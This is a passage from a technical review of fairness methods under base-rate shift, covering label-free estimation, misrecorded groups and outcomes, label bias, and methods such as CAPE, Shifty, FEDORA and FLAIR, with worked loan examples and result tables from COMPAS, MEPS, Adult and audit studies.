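When outcomes are missing, Asiaee and Aryan use two methods to estimate a group's new base rate, expectation–maximisation (EM) and black-box shift estimation. As an example, suppose half of a group's past applicants repaid, and a calibrated model scores each applicant either 0.8 or 0.2. Among the group's new applicants, 62% score 0.8.

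EM first takes the average score, 0.572, as its estimate of the new base rate. It then corrects the scores for that rate, which turns 0.8 into 0.842 and 0.2 into 0.250, and the average rises to 0.618. The next two rounds give 0.646 and 0.664, and the estimate settles at 0.70. If the bank approves everyone who scores 0.8, black-box shift estimation gives the same estimate in one step.

EM relies on well-calibrated scores, while black-box shift estimation relies only on the model's error rates. Asiaee and Aryan recommend EM when calibration is good and black-box shift estimation when the model may be misspecified. In their experiments, the two methods performed almost identically.

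The black-box method estimates a base rate without outcomes, which makes the estimate less precise than one based on outcomes. When about half of the applicants repay and the model approves about half, the standard error of the estimate is 1/J times as large. For the same precision, the bank needs 2.4 times as many records when J is 0.65 and 11 times as many when J is 0.3. Any inaccuracy in the model's known error rates adds further error to the estimate.

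In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, about 500 new applicants per group brought the approval gap below 0.05, but that many would not be enough to estimate c. At a J of 0.65, the standard error of c would be about 0.049, as large as the change in c between Adult and ACSIncome. TAP-GPPS still closes the gap because it counts actual approvals. A bank that wanted c for the resampling method would need far more applicants.

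Both methods assume that the distribution of features within each group and outcome stays the same, so if incomes fell among people who still repay, the methods would wrongly estimate a fall in repayment. Asiaee and Aryan used synthetic data and Adult records resampled to satisfy the assumption, so their published results can't show how much this error matters. They also describe tests that split COMPAS and the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS) by year, but report no results for either.

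### Reoffending and medical visits from one year to the next

Biswas and Mukherjee (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, tested label-free estimation on records from successive years. In COMPAS, they trained on 4,278 defendants screened in 2013 and tested on 1,809 screened in 2014, with reoffending as the outcome. In MEPS, they trained on the 2015 survey and tested on the 2016 survey, each with more than 32,000 people, and the outcome was whether a person made at least ten medical visits. They estimated the new base rates with a method similar to black-box shift estimation, but used the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions.

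| Data | Group | Old base rate | New base rate | Label-free estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Black defendants | 0.486 | 0.706 | 0.644 |
| COMPAS | White defendants | 0.327 | 0.636 | 0.592 |
| COMPAS | Difference (c) | 0.159 | 0.070 | 0.052 |
| MEPS | White respondents | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.273 |
| MEPS | Non-white respondents | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.123 |
| MEPS | Difference (c) | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.150 |

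In COMPAS, the recorded rate rose by 31 points for white defendants and 22 points for Black defendants, so c fell to 44% of its old value. The estimates were too low for both groups, by 4 and 6 points, but these errors partly cancelled, so the implied c was off by only 0.018, compared with 0.089 if the 2013 value had been kept.

In MEPS, c hardly changed. The old value was off by 0.007 and the new estimate by 0.014, so keeping the old value would have been more accurate than updating it, even though the estimate used 32,000 new records, far more than most institutions could collect for the purpose. The break-even rule predicts this result when the shift is small.

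The jump in COMPAS is suspiciously large, since reoffending among white defendants is unlikely to have nearly doubled in a year. Defendants screened later have been followed for less time, and the recorded rate can change a great deal depending on how incomplete follow-up is handled. Biswas and Mukherjee warn that changes in base rates alone may not explain the differences between years, but they don't examine the cause of the jump.

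Their own method, CAPE, uses the estimated base rates to choose a model for each group. It trains ten classifiers per group on data resampled to base rates of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. It then estimates the group's new base rate and picks the classifier whose share of positive predictions is closest to that estimate. The goal is "proportional equality", which means the ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions should match the ratio between their true base rates. For example, if one group reoffends twice as often, the model should flag it twice as often. This goal differs from both demographic parity and equalized odds.

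The next table compares CAPE's results on the 2014 COMPAS records with those of reweighing and of a model trained only for accuracy. A positive prediction is a prediction that the defendant will reoffend.

| Method | Black defendants flagged | White defendants flagged | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 54.2% | 28.4% | 25.9% | 13.2% |
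| Reweighing | 36.3% | 42.5% | 13.9% | 28.3% |
| CAPE | 62.3% | 61.2% | 38.0% | 46.1% |
| Actually reoffended | 70.6% | 63.6% | | |

The model trained for accuracy flagged the two groups at roughly their 2013 rates, as expected, since its training data came only from 2013. CAPE came much closer to the 2014 rates. The difference between the two ratios, which is zero under perfect proportional equality, fell from .376 to .082. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 64.0% for white defendants and from 68.4% to 69.4% for Black defendants.

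Reweighing shifted the disadvantage from Black to white defendants. It flagged white defendants 6 points more often than Black defendants, although white defendants reoffended 7 points less often in the 2014 records. The true value of c had fallen but was still positive, whereas reweighing assumes it is zero. The features may have changed as well, so we can't attribute the whole reversal to the wrong value of c. A report giving only the size of the gap would hide this reversal, showing the gap shrinking from 26 points to 6.

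CAPE's improvement came with more false positives, which its fairness measure doesn't include. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share flagged rose from 13% to 46% for white defendants and from 26% to 38% for Black defendants. If the 2014 base rates are real, the extra flagging is a tradeoff for catching more people who do reoffend. If they largely reflect how the records were compiled, CAPE adapted the model to an error and so marked many more people as dangerous.

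CAPE also needs new cases in batches. When Biswas and Mukherjee gave it one defendant at a time, it flagged only 56% of Black defendants and 45% of white defendants, because a base rate is hard to estimate from a single record. A court that assesses people as they arrive would have to wait for a batch or rely on an estimate from earlier cases.

### Getting the sign wrong

Some corrections assume which group is behind without estimating by how much. The two misdirected corrections in the study of Ontario college students by McConvey and colleagues did this. The researchers couldn't modify the college's vendor-supplied early-warning system, so they built a replica and applied the corrections to its predictions for 42,138 students. The code took the smaller group to be disadvantaged. For residency, that group was international students, who were actually ahead. The study reports how often the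 replica predicted success in each group and how often it was right. Putting those rates into the black-box formula gives completion rates of about 66% for domestic students and 84% for international students. With domestic students as group A, c was about −0.19, but the code treated it as positive.

| Method | Domestic students predicted to succeed | International students predicted to succeed | Gap |
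|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 75.6% | 91.6% | 16 points |
| Reject option | 71.3% | 92.1% | 21 points |
| Bias mitigation | 75.6% | 95.6% | 20 points |

The reject-option method relabels students whose scores fall near the cut-off, between 0.4 and 0.6. It predicts success for those in the supposedly disadvantaged group and failure for the others near the cut-off. The bias-mitigation method uses a second model to estimate how each prediction would change if the student belonged to the other group, and replaces the predictions that seem most biased. It changed 706 predictions, all of them for international students. Repeating the procedure with 20 random seeds gave the same pattern every time.

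The international students didn't necessarily gain from this. Advisers contact students who are predicted to fail, so students predicted to succeed aren't offered help. Among international students who went on to fail or leave, the share wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 77% under bias mitigation.

Neither method takes a number for c, but the gap formula indicates roughly how serious such a mistake would be for a method that does. If the true value is −0.19 and a college enters 0.19, the error is 0.38, twice the error from assuming no difference.

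McConvey and colleagues then reran both methods with the disadvantaged group defined as the one with the lower rate of predicted success. The reject-option method now narrowed the gap to 8.6 points, but it also raised the share of struggling domestic students wrongly predicted to succeed from 44% to 50%. Bias mitigation changed no predictions, because its thresholds worked only when the group to be helped was a minority. The researchers caution that a lower predicted rate doesn't prove disadvantage either, and suggest that institutions work with students and staff to decide which group is disadvantaged.

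For age and gender, the smallest group also had the lowest rate of predicted success, so the size rule happened to pick the group with the lowest rate. A college that tested the software only on those two attributes would have missed the fault.

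## Errors in recorded groups and outcomes

A larger sample reduces the random error in c, but it doesn't help if the records are wrong. A bank may put applicants in the wrong group because they left the question about their group blank or because software guessed it from their names. A recorded outcome may reflect the prejudice of whoever made the decision. Either kind of error can make c too small or too large.

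### Random errors in the recorded group

Survey respondents sometimes hide their group for fear of discrimination. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, worked out how such errors affect a measured difference between two groups. Their model has two error rates:

- α is the share of people recorded in group A who truly belong to group B
- β is the share of people recorded in group B who truly belong to group A.

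The model assumes that misrecorded people are typical of their true group, with the same mix of features and outcomes. Each recorded group is then a mixture of the two true groups, and so is its base rate:

recorded p₁ = (1 − α) · p₁ + α · p₀

recorded p₀ = β · p₁ + (1 − β) · p₀.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

recorded c = (1 − α − β) · c.

If α and β are both 0.1, the bank's base rates of 0.68 and 0.32 are recorded as 0.644 and 0.356. The recorded c is 0.288, which is 20% below the true value. The model requires α + β to be less than 1, because at 1 the recorded groups contain no information about the true ones.

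The error is most harmful when a bank records groups differently in its old and new data. Suppose the training data are accurate, but the bank has to guess the groups of its new applicants, with α and β again at 0.1. If c is still 0.36, the bank will estimate 0.288 and correct for a shift that never happened. With a separation J of 0.65, this correction gives group A 4.7 points more approvals. If c has fallen to 0.216, the bank will estimate 0.173, and the correction still reduces the gap from 9.4 points to 2.8.

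α and β are not the chances of misrecording a member of each group, and the difference matters when the groups are unequal. Suppose group A makes up 80% of applicants and the bank misrecords a random 10% of each group. Only 2.7% of the people recorded in group A are then in the wrong place, but 31% of those recorded in group B are, because group A is so much larger. The recorded c is a third too low.

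A bank that knows α and β can correct the recorded c by dividing it by (1 − α − β), although this magnifies any sampling error. Lamy and colleagues cite several algorithms that estimate the two rates from the noisy data alone. The rates can also be known exactly when a data publisher adds errors on purpose to protect privacy. Under differential privacy, a standard guarantee in which a smaller ε means stronger protection, the publisher must flip each person's group with a probability of at least 1/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 1 this minimum is 27%, and with equal groups the recorded c is less than half the true c.

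The same identity applies to the approval gap. If an in-processing algorithm completely closes the gap between the recorded groups, it also closes the gap between the true groups, so the bank needs to know α and β only if it tolerates some gap. For example, when both are 0.1, the bank must keep the recorded gap below 4 points to keep the true gap below 5. The method of Lamy and colleagues estimates α and β, tightens the tolerance accordingly and then runs any ordinary fair training algorithm. They derive a similar rule for equal true positive rates, with α and β measured only among people with positive outcomes.

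### Errors that depend on the outcome

The identity fails if the errors are related to the outcome, and c can then be too large. Suppose bank employees guess missing groups and tend to assume that people who repay belong to group A. They record 40 of group B's repayers as group A and 40 of group A's defaulters as group B.

| | Repaid | Defaulted | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, true | 340 | 160 | 0.68 |
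| Group B, true | 160 | 340 | 0.32 |
| Group A, recorded | 380 | 120 | 0.76 |
| Group B, recorded | 120 | 380 | 0.24 |

The recorded c is 0.52 instead of 0.36, although only 8% of the records are wrong. Applying the identity with α and β both equal to 0.08 would give a recorded c of 0.30.

Errors in recorded group can be correlated with the outcome even when nobody looks at the outcome to assign the group. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a common American method, estimates the probability that a person belongs to each of six racial and ethnic groups from their surname and the make-up of their neighbourhood. If members of a minority who live in mostly white areas are richer and repay loans more often than other members, BISG will tend to count the minority's best borrowers as white.

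Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, studied how errors in group probabilities affect comparisons between groups. In their simulations, a larger sample reduced the sampling error but left the bias unchanged. They express the bias using two unknowns, ε and ε′, each of which is the average error in the group probability among one set of people. They apply the formula mainly to a model's error rates, but its general form also covers base rates, where the two sets are people with positive outcomes and people with negative ones.

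Suppose the estimated probability of belonging to group A in the bank's training data averages 3 points too high for repayers and 3 points too low for defaulters. The estimated c is then 0.42 instead of 0.36. If the probability averages 3 points too high for both, group A looks larger than it is, but the estimated c stays at 0.36. An overall check of the estimated group sizes would detect the second error, which is harmless here, and miss the first.

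Since ε and ε′ are unknown, Wastvedt and colleagues propose trying a range of values and reporting the range of results. They tested this on a model that predicts osteoporosis diagnoses, using 100,000 records of women enrolled in Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. When they assumed that errors in the race data were unrelated to the model's errors, they could still see some differences between groups in the false positive rate, even at high levels of error. When they assumed that the two kinds of error were perfectly correlated and the estimated group sizes were off by 20%, the ranges for all four groups they compared overlapped, so they could no longer tell whether the model treated any group differently.

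They consider that case extreme, and reasonably argue that having an unusual surname for one's group has little to do with osteoporosis. The argument would be weaker for loans, because neighbourhood is related to income. BISG also guesses some groups better than others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scores 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest groups, but 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. For such small groups, sampling error will often be a bigger problem than the bias, as it was in most of the simulations, with samples of up to 10,000.

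### Experiments with flipped and inferred groups

Roh and colleagues tested their resampling method on artificial training data in which they had randomly flipped some of the recorded groups. They call the results preliminary. Disparity again means the largest deviation in the rate of positive predictions.

| Groups flipped | Disparity, FairBatch alone | Disparity, with resampling | Accuracy, FairBatch alone | Accuracy, with resampling |
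|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | .087 | .069 | 81.8% | 80.8% |
| 30% | .165 | .101 | 86.4% | 82.3% |
| 50% | .250 | .142 | 88.3% | 83.8% |

Random flips in the recorded group labels shouldn't affect an algorithm that completely closes the gap between the recorded groups, so FairBatch presumably didn't close it completely. Its adjustments to the training batches have less effect when each recorded group is a mixture of both true groups.

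Resampling helped at every level, but the last row shows that it didn't do so by recovering the true groups. With half the groups flipped, the recorded group is random, so the features contain no information about it. If two such groups have different base rates, a model can equalise approvals between them only by separating positive from negative cases less well. That also narrows the gap between the true groups, but here it lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

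*Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) covers more methods. It tests six of them, including reweighing, resampling, adversarial debiasing and separate thresholds for each group, on three datasets:

- 7,214 COMPAS records, with race as the group
- 30,000 credit card clients, with gender as the group
- 736 politicians whose party a model predicts from their tweets, also with gender as the group.

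For the first two, the researchers simulated guesses about the group at 11 levels of accuracy, from 0% to 100%. They measured fairness by dividing the lower group's rate of positive predictions by the higher group's, so 1 means parity.

When guesses of people's groups were more than 50% accurate, better guesses generally made the predictions fairer and hardly changed their accuracy. At 75%, all six methods gave fairer predictions than no correction on all three datasets. Wrong guesses harmed separate thresholds and resampling the most. They least harmed the disparate impact remover, which edits the features so that their distributions look alike in both groups. The study recommends using inferred groups only if the guesses are at least 75% accurate.

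For the politicians, the researchers used three existing models to infer gender from social media posts. The best model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for men and for women) of 76.5%. The fairness ratio was 0.52 without a correction, at best 0.73 with inferred gender, and at best 0.94 with true gender. Inferred gender therefore gave about half the improvement that true gender did, though the test set was small (a fifth of 736 people).

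Group labels guessed with 75% accuracy may be good enough to run a fairness method, but they give a poor estimate of c. If the groups are equal in size and the guesses are equally accurate for both, α and β are both 0.25 and the recorded c is half the true c. A bank whose true c is 0.216 would estimate 0.108, which is 30% of its training value. The correction stopped helping at about that percentage in the experiments of Roh and colleagues.

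The study also found that it made little difference whether the guesses were more accurate for one group than for the other. But the errors in all three of its simulated patterns depended only on the group. It didn't simulate errors that depend on the outcome, which can make c too large.

### Outcomes that reflect past discrimination

Label bias means that recorded outcomes are systematically wrong for some groups. If managers rejected good applicants from group B, the correlation c calculated from their decisions will match the records but not the true relationship between group and applicant quality.

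Brown and Dai, in *Label Bias, Label Shift* (2020), use a simple model of this. Some negative outcomes in the favoured group A become positive in the records, with probability ρ_A, and some positive outcomes in group B become negative, with probability ρ_B. With true base rates p₁ and p₀, the recorded difference works out as

recorded c = c + ρ_A · (1 − p₁) + ρ_B · p₀.

Both extra terms are positive, so errors of this kind always raise the measured c, whereas random errors in the recorded groups shrink it. If 30% of each group truly qualify and both error rates are 10%, the recorded base rates are 37% and 27%, which gives a measured c of 0.10 when the true value is zero.

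Brown and Dai note that most work on label bias assumes equal true base rates, which would make zero the correct value of c and justify reweighing. No one can confirm this assumption from the records. A recorded c of 0.10 is equally consistent with a true difference of 0.10 and no bias, and with a true difference of 0.05 and bias that adds the other 0.05.

The consequences depend on the definition of fairness. Under demographic parity, a model with equal approval rates on the training records will keep them as long as the applicants stay the same, however biased the recorded outcomes are. Resampling the data to correct that bias would do harm. Suppose the bank decides that its recorded c of 0.36 should be 0.216 because its staff recorded outcomes unfairly, and resamples its data to match. The training data would no longer resemble the applicants, who haven't changed. With a J of 0.65, measured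 against the recorded outcomes, group A would get 9.4 percentage points more approvals. The remedy for biased records is to change the recorded outcomes, because resampling corrects for a change in the applicants. Biased records can violate equalized odds even when the applicants stay the same, because true and false positive rates depend on who really would have repaid.

Label bias also makes a shift harder to interpret. If c is smaller in new records, the groups may have become more alike, or the people keeping the records may have become less biased. Incomplete follow-up could have a similar effect, as it may have in the 2014 COMPAS data.

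Brown and Dai tested several fairness methods on artificial data and on the Adult data, with race as the group, while varying both the true base rates and the label bias. Most methods held up well in most combinations. There were two main exceptions, both on the artificial data:

- A post-processing method called calibrated equalized odds gave very different results depending on whether the training errors affected both groups or only group B. The number of errors mattered little.
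- Models trained on reweighed data could look unfair when the test outcomes contained errors in both groups, even though they were fair on the true outcomes.

Every model was trained on data in which the groups' true base rates were equal, so these results provide little evidence about records in which the difference between groups is partly real and partly due to bias.

### Estimating the bias from audit studies

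In an audit study, researchers send employers fictitious applications that are alike on average except for the applicants' group, so the true c is zero by design and any difference in callbacks measures discrimination. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses a study of age discrimination that sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones.

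To repair the outcomes, the researchers trained a random forest to predict callbacks and used it to score each résumé twice, once as younger and once as older. The difference between the two scores estimates how much age mattered for that résumé. They then removed callbacks from the younger applicants who seemed to have gained most from their age, and gave callbacks to an equal number of older applicants, until both groups had the same callback rate.

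They compared this with a common correction that deletes older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups have the same callback rate. The table shows the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older applicants, so a positive figure means the model favours younger applicants.

| Training data (random forest) | Recorded test outcomes | Repaired test outcomes |
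|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | .038 | |
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | −.031 | .042 |
| Outcomes repaired | | .017 |

Deletion seems to have overcorrected and put younger applicants at a disadvantage when the model is judged by the recorded outcomes, but the same model still favours them when it is judged by the repaired outcomes. With a neural network, the figure on repaired outcomes was .095. Doubling the discrimination in the data moved the random forest's two figures further apart, to −.038 on recorded outcomes and .133 on repaired outcomes.

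The model was still unfair after deletion set c to zero, the true value here. Getting c right corrects the number of positive outcomes in each group, but the wrong people can still have them. The remaining data included younger applicants who got callbacks because of their age, and the model learned from them.

The repaired outcomes are estimates, however, and Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they have no record of who deserved a callback. The comparison also favors the model trained on repaired outcomes, because the same procedure repaired the outcomes used to test it. Callbacks were also hard to predict, with the models scoring below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

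### How much error a fairness result can withstand

Most institutions have no audit study, but they can ask how wrong their records would have to be to overturn a result. The worst-case error in c is easy to calculate. If at most 5% of all recorded outcomes are wrong and the groups are equal in size, c can be off by up to 0.10, because all the errors could fall in one group. If one group makes up only 20% of the population, c can be off by up to 0.25.

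Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, calculate how much a measure of a model's fairness could vary if some recorded outcomes are wrong. The user draws a diagram of what influences what and sets a limit on the share of wrong outcomes. A solver then finds the highest and lowest values of the measure consistent with the data. They applied this method to 14 datasets common in fairness research. In about 70% of them, they judged the recorded outcome to be an imperfect stand-in for the real one. COMPAS, for example, counts recorded reoffending because nobody can observe all reoffending.

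Demographic parity was the most robust measure, as expected, since it doesn't use outcomes. Equalized odds was less robust, and predictive parity was the least robust. For a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult data, the worst-case violation reached its maximum possible value when up to 5% of outcomes could be wrong and up to 5% of the population could be missing from the data.

These are worst cases, and real errors are unlikely to fall in the most damaging places. Extra assumptions narrow the range considerably. On COMPAS, Fawkes and colleagues got different ranges depending on whether they assumed that every recorded offence was real or that every real offence was recorded. They recommend starting with few assumptions to make clear which ones the result depends on.

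With stronger assumptions, one can estimate the true outcomes instead of bounding them. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, treat each recorded decision as a faulty measurement of the decision the person deserved. They assume that:

- among people with the same relevant characteristics, both groups deserve a favourable decision equally often
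- unfairness works in one direction only, so nobody in the disadvantaged group gets an undeserved favourable decision and nobody in the advantaged group is denied a deserved one
- some further characteristic, such as the quality of a résumé, affects what people deserve but not how unfairly decision-makers treat them.

An example shows why this is enough. Suppose employers call back 15% of weak résumés and 30% of strong ones from the disadvantaged group, and 28% and 46% from the advantaged group. Unfair rejections remove the same fraction of deserved callbacks from weak and strong résumés, so strong résumés must deserve callbacks twice as often. In the advantaged group, undeserved callbacks remove the same fraction of deserved rejections from weak and strong résumés. The rejection rates there are 72% and 54%, so strong résumés must deserve rejection 0.75 times as often as weak ones. Both conditions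 hold only if 20% of weak and 40% of strong résumés deserve a callback. Employers must therefore have denied a quarter of deserved callbacks in the disadvantaged group and called back a tenth of the résumés that deserved rejection in the advantaged group.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers 4,870 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, which gives a recorded c of 0.032. The method estimates that 1.6% of the decisions differed from the deserved ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.4%.

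That total adds little to the raw callback rates, because when names are assigned at random and half are white-sounding, the assumptions imply that the share of wrong decisions is half of c. The method is more informative about where the errors lie. It attributes most of them to discrimination against Black applicants and few to favouritism towards white applicants. It also finds a cluster of 100 to 200 applicants, almost all for sales representative jobs, whose estimated chance of being denied a deserved callback was around 60%.

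The estimates depend on the assumptions, and Zhang and colleagues provide formulas for relaxing each one by a chosen amount. In simulations with 2,000 records, their 95% confidence interval contained the true share of wrong decisions 95.4% of the time when the assumptions held. That rate fell to 85.1% when they let unfairness also work in the opposite direction with a probability of 10%. With 4,000 records, it fell to 83.6%, presumably because the extra data narrowed the interval around a wrong value.

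## Methods that use a range or no value at all

A bank that doesn't trust any single value of c can give its method a range of values or use a method that doesn't need c.

### Ranges around the true value

Roh and colleagues tested ranges on their artificial data, using FairBatch and true values of c from 10% to 70% of the training value. Each range was centred on the true value and extended 10%, 50% or 100% to either side. With the 10% ranges, the correction still improved fairness and accuracy, much as it had with the exact value. With the 50% ranges the improvement was smaller, and with the 100% ranges the results converged to the uncorrected baseline.

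These percentages must be points on the scale of the training value. If they were relative to the true value, a range of ±100% around a true value of 10% would run only from 0% to 20%, and the method would still correct most of the shift.

The results follow from the method's minimal-change objective, which selects the permitted value nearest to the training value. The next table shows the effect for some of the true values in the experiment, with all figures given as percentages of the training value.

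| True value | Error without correction | ±10: value used (error) | ±50: value used (error) | ±100: value used (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 20% (10) | 60% (50) | 100% (90) |
| 40% | 60 | 50% (10) | 90% (50) | 100% (60) |
| 70% | 30 | 80% (10) | 100% (30) | 100% (30) |

Until the range reaches the training value, the remaining error is half the range's width. Once it does, the method changes nothing.

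### When a range is safe

Roh and colleagues conclude that their method does at least as well as the baseline even without any information about the shift. With the widest range, this is true because the method doesn't change the data. The gap formula supports the same conclusion for any range that contains the true value, whether or not the range is centred on it. The method then uses a value between the training value and the true value, which can't be further from the truth than the training value is. Because the correction never overshoots, it also can't shift the disadvantage to the other group.

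The experiment doesn't cover ranges that miss the true value, and these can do harm. For the bank, with a training value of 0.36 and a true value of 0.216, a range of 0.03 to 0.06 would make the method use 0.06. With a separation J of 0.65, the gap would be 10.1 points, compared with 9.4 for the baseline. A range of 0.40 to 0.45 would move c in the wrong direction and widen the gap to 12 points. A range of 0.25 to 0.30 also misses the true value but would still reduce the gap to 5.5 points. When c has fallen, only the upper end of the range matters, so that is the only limit the bank needs to estimate reliably.

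Even a range that contains the true value can do slight harm if the in-processing algorithm leaves a gap between the groups even when c is correct. Suppose the algorithm always leaves group A 3 points ahead and c has fallen by only 0.02. The two errors partly cancel, so the baseline's gap is 1.7 points. Correcting c exactly would widen it to 3 points.

In practice the bank would estimate the range from a sample. With 1,000 recent loans, half from each group, an ordinary 90% interval extends about 0.05 to either side of the estimate. Given this interval, the method would typically use a value of about 0.27 and leave a gap of 3.3 points, while using the estimate itself would leave 1.6 points on average. The more conservative interval that Roh and colleagues derive from Hoeffding's inequality would leave 7.9 of the original 9.4 points.

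The range helps more when data are scarce. With 100 loans, the point estimate makes things worse about one time in seven, while the ordinary interval almost never does. But more than half the time that interval includes the training value, so the bank gets no correction. If c hasn't changed, a point estimate nearly always moves the data away from the right value, whereas a 90% interval leaves them unchanged nine times in ten.

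A bank could use the middle of the range instead. For a range of 0.15 to 0.28, the middle is off by at most 0.065, while the upper end can be off by 0.13. But the bank then loses its protection against doing worse than the baseline. If the range is 0.05 to 0.35 and the true value is 0.35, the middle is off by 0.15 and the training value by only 0.01.

### Choosing among finished models

Shifty, a method by Giguere and colleagues, trains candidate models on the unaltered records and selects only those that are fair under the shifted distribution. This can work because a model that looks unfair on old data may be fair on new data. In the bank example, a model that approves past applicants from group A at a rate 9.4 percentage points higher than those from the other group would approve new applicants from both groups at the same rate. Weakening the fairness penalty might produce such a model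 by accident.

Roh and colleagues compared Shifty with resampling, using FairBatch for both. They gave each method the exact information it needed about the new distribution, which was the value of c for resampling and the full test distribution for Shifty.

| Data and goal | FairBatch alone | With Shifty | With resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, demographic parity | .048 ± .000 | .024 ± .008 | .003 ± .001 |
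| Synthetic, parity and equalized odds | .091 ± .005 | .063 ± .008 | .058 ± .001 |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | .038 ± .013 | .029 ± .001 | .027 ± .001 |
| COMPAS, parity and equalized odds | .187 ± .019 | .162 ± .025 | .130 ± .014 |

When the goal was parity alone, Shifty halved the disparity on the artificial data and resampling nearly eliminated it. On COMPAS, the two methods performed almost equally. For parity and equalized odds together, both methods left more than 60% of the disparity on both datasets. Roh and colleagues attribute resampling's advantage to training a new model, since Shifty can only select from models trained on the old data. Resampling was more accurate, but by at most 0.8 points.

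Neither method had a wrong target, so this comparison doesn't show which one tolerates errors better. In theory the choice makes little difference, because a model that passes a parity test at the wrong value of c and a model trained for that wrong value both have a gap of J times the error in c at the true value.

A bank could require candidate models to pass at both ends of a range of c, but a model's accuracy limits how small its gap can be at both. By the gap formula, the gap changes by J points for every point of c. If J is 0.65, the gap changes by 8.5 points between c = 0.15 and c = 0.28, so it must be at least 4.2 points at one end or the other. Only a less accurate model could stay below 4.2 points at both ends.

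### Learning from several populations

The same limit applies to methods meant to be fair in unseen populations. If c can take any value in those populations, no fixed model that is better than chance can satisfy demographic parity in all of them, unless something else about the people changes to compensate. Methods that learn from several populations, or domains, therefore rely on different assumptions.

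Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously*, propose FEDORA, which learns to split an image into its meaning, style and sensitive attribute. In the paper's images of coloured digits, these are the digit, its colour and the background colour. FEDORA then keeps the digit and generates a new image with the other two parts drawn at random. Training penalises the classifier if its prediction changes between the two images, or if positive predictions differ between groups in either the original or the generated data.

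FEDORA has no setting for c, but it still assumes values for it. The original images have the values of c found in the training domains. In the generated images, the background is drawn without regard to the digit, so c should be close to zero.

FEDORA's central assumption is that people with the same features and group have the same chance of a positive outcome in every domain. Asiaee and Aryan assume instead that people with the same outcome and group have the same mix of features. Both assumptions can hold for digits, because the image leaves almost no doubt about the digit, but they usually conflict for loans. In the earlier example, when group A's base rate fell from 0.68 to 0.608, an applicant's estimated chance of repaying fell from 60% to 52%, even though the applicant's income and debts stayed the same. FEDORA's assumption rules out such a change.

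The researchers left out one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one left out. The table shows a parity score, where 1 is fair, and then accuracy. The tasks are to predict age from faces (with gender as the group and race as the domain), whether a photo was taken outdoors, and whether a pedestrian stopped by New York police had a weapon. FATDM is an earlier method for unseen domains that addresses changes in the features but not in c.

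| Data | Ordinary training | Resampling | FATDM | FEDORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | .51, 93.1% | .57, 80.9% | .67, 92.5% | .70, 93.4% |
| Photos | .80, 68.8% | .73, 71.1% | .84, 80.2% | .92, 83.1% |
| Police stops | .90, 59.1% | .86, 55.3% | .87, 59.7% | .97, 60.0% |

FEDORA had the best score on all three datasets and was no less accurate than ordinary training. On the face images, its lead over FATDM is small compared with the spread between runs. Removing the generated images lowered its score there from .70 to .58, and removing the fairness penalty lowered it to .42. Roh and colleagues' method (the resampling column) did poorly, but it was at a disadvantage because it needs a sample from the new population, which this setting doesn't allow.

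The digit results are harder to accept. In the domain with green digits, FEDORA scored .98 with the fairness penalty and .44 without it, and its accuracy was 97.9% both times. Two models with that accuracy can disagree on at most about 4% of images. If the score is the lower group's rate divided by the higher group's, so few disagreements can't explain the gap between the scores unless one background colour appears on no more than about 15% of the images. In the domain with red digits, where the correlation was strongest, FEDORA scored only .23.

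Zhao and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gap in a new population:

new gap ≤ average gap in the training domains + √2 · (distance from the new population to the nearest training domain) + √2 · (largest distance between two training domains).

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The paper notes that training can't control the middle term, because it depends on an unseen population. The published constants also seem too small. For the bank's uncorrected baseline, with a single training domain and no gap in that domain, the formula allows a gap of at most 7.5 points (9.0 with base-2 logarithms), but the actual gap is 9.4.

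### Digits with different correlations

*Learning Fair Invariant Representations under Covariate and Correlation Shifts Simultaneously* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach with its method, FLAIR. FLAIR separates style from content, which it assumes is the same in every domain. It then sorts each group's content into clusters and adjusts the clusters until both groups are equally likely to fall into corresponding ones. The classifier receives only a blend of cluster averages, which should carry little information about the group.

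Their main test uses handwritten digits. The groups are the colours red and green, and the outcome is whether the digit is 5 or higher. Each of six domains has its own angle of rotation and its own correlation between colour and outcome, from 0 to 0.8. The table shows results for each domain from a model that was not trained on it. The gap is the full difference in positive predictions.

| Rotation | Stated correlation | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, FLAIR | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, FLAIR |
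|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | .04 | .02 | 92.0% | 93.1% |
| 15° | 0.8 | .32 | .18 | 98.3% | 90.9% |
| 30° | 0.5 | .15 | .12 | 98.0% | 91.8% |
| 45° | 0.1 | .35 | .28 | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| 60° | 0.3 | .29 | .24 | 98.0% | 92.0% |
| 75° | 0.6 | .17 | .11 | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| Average | | .221 | .157 | 96.6% | 91.9% |

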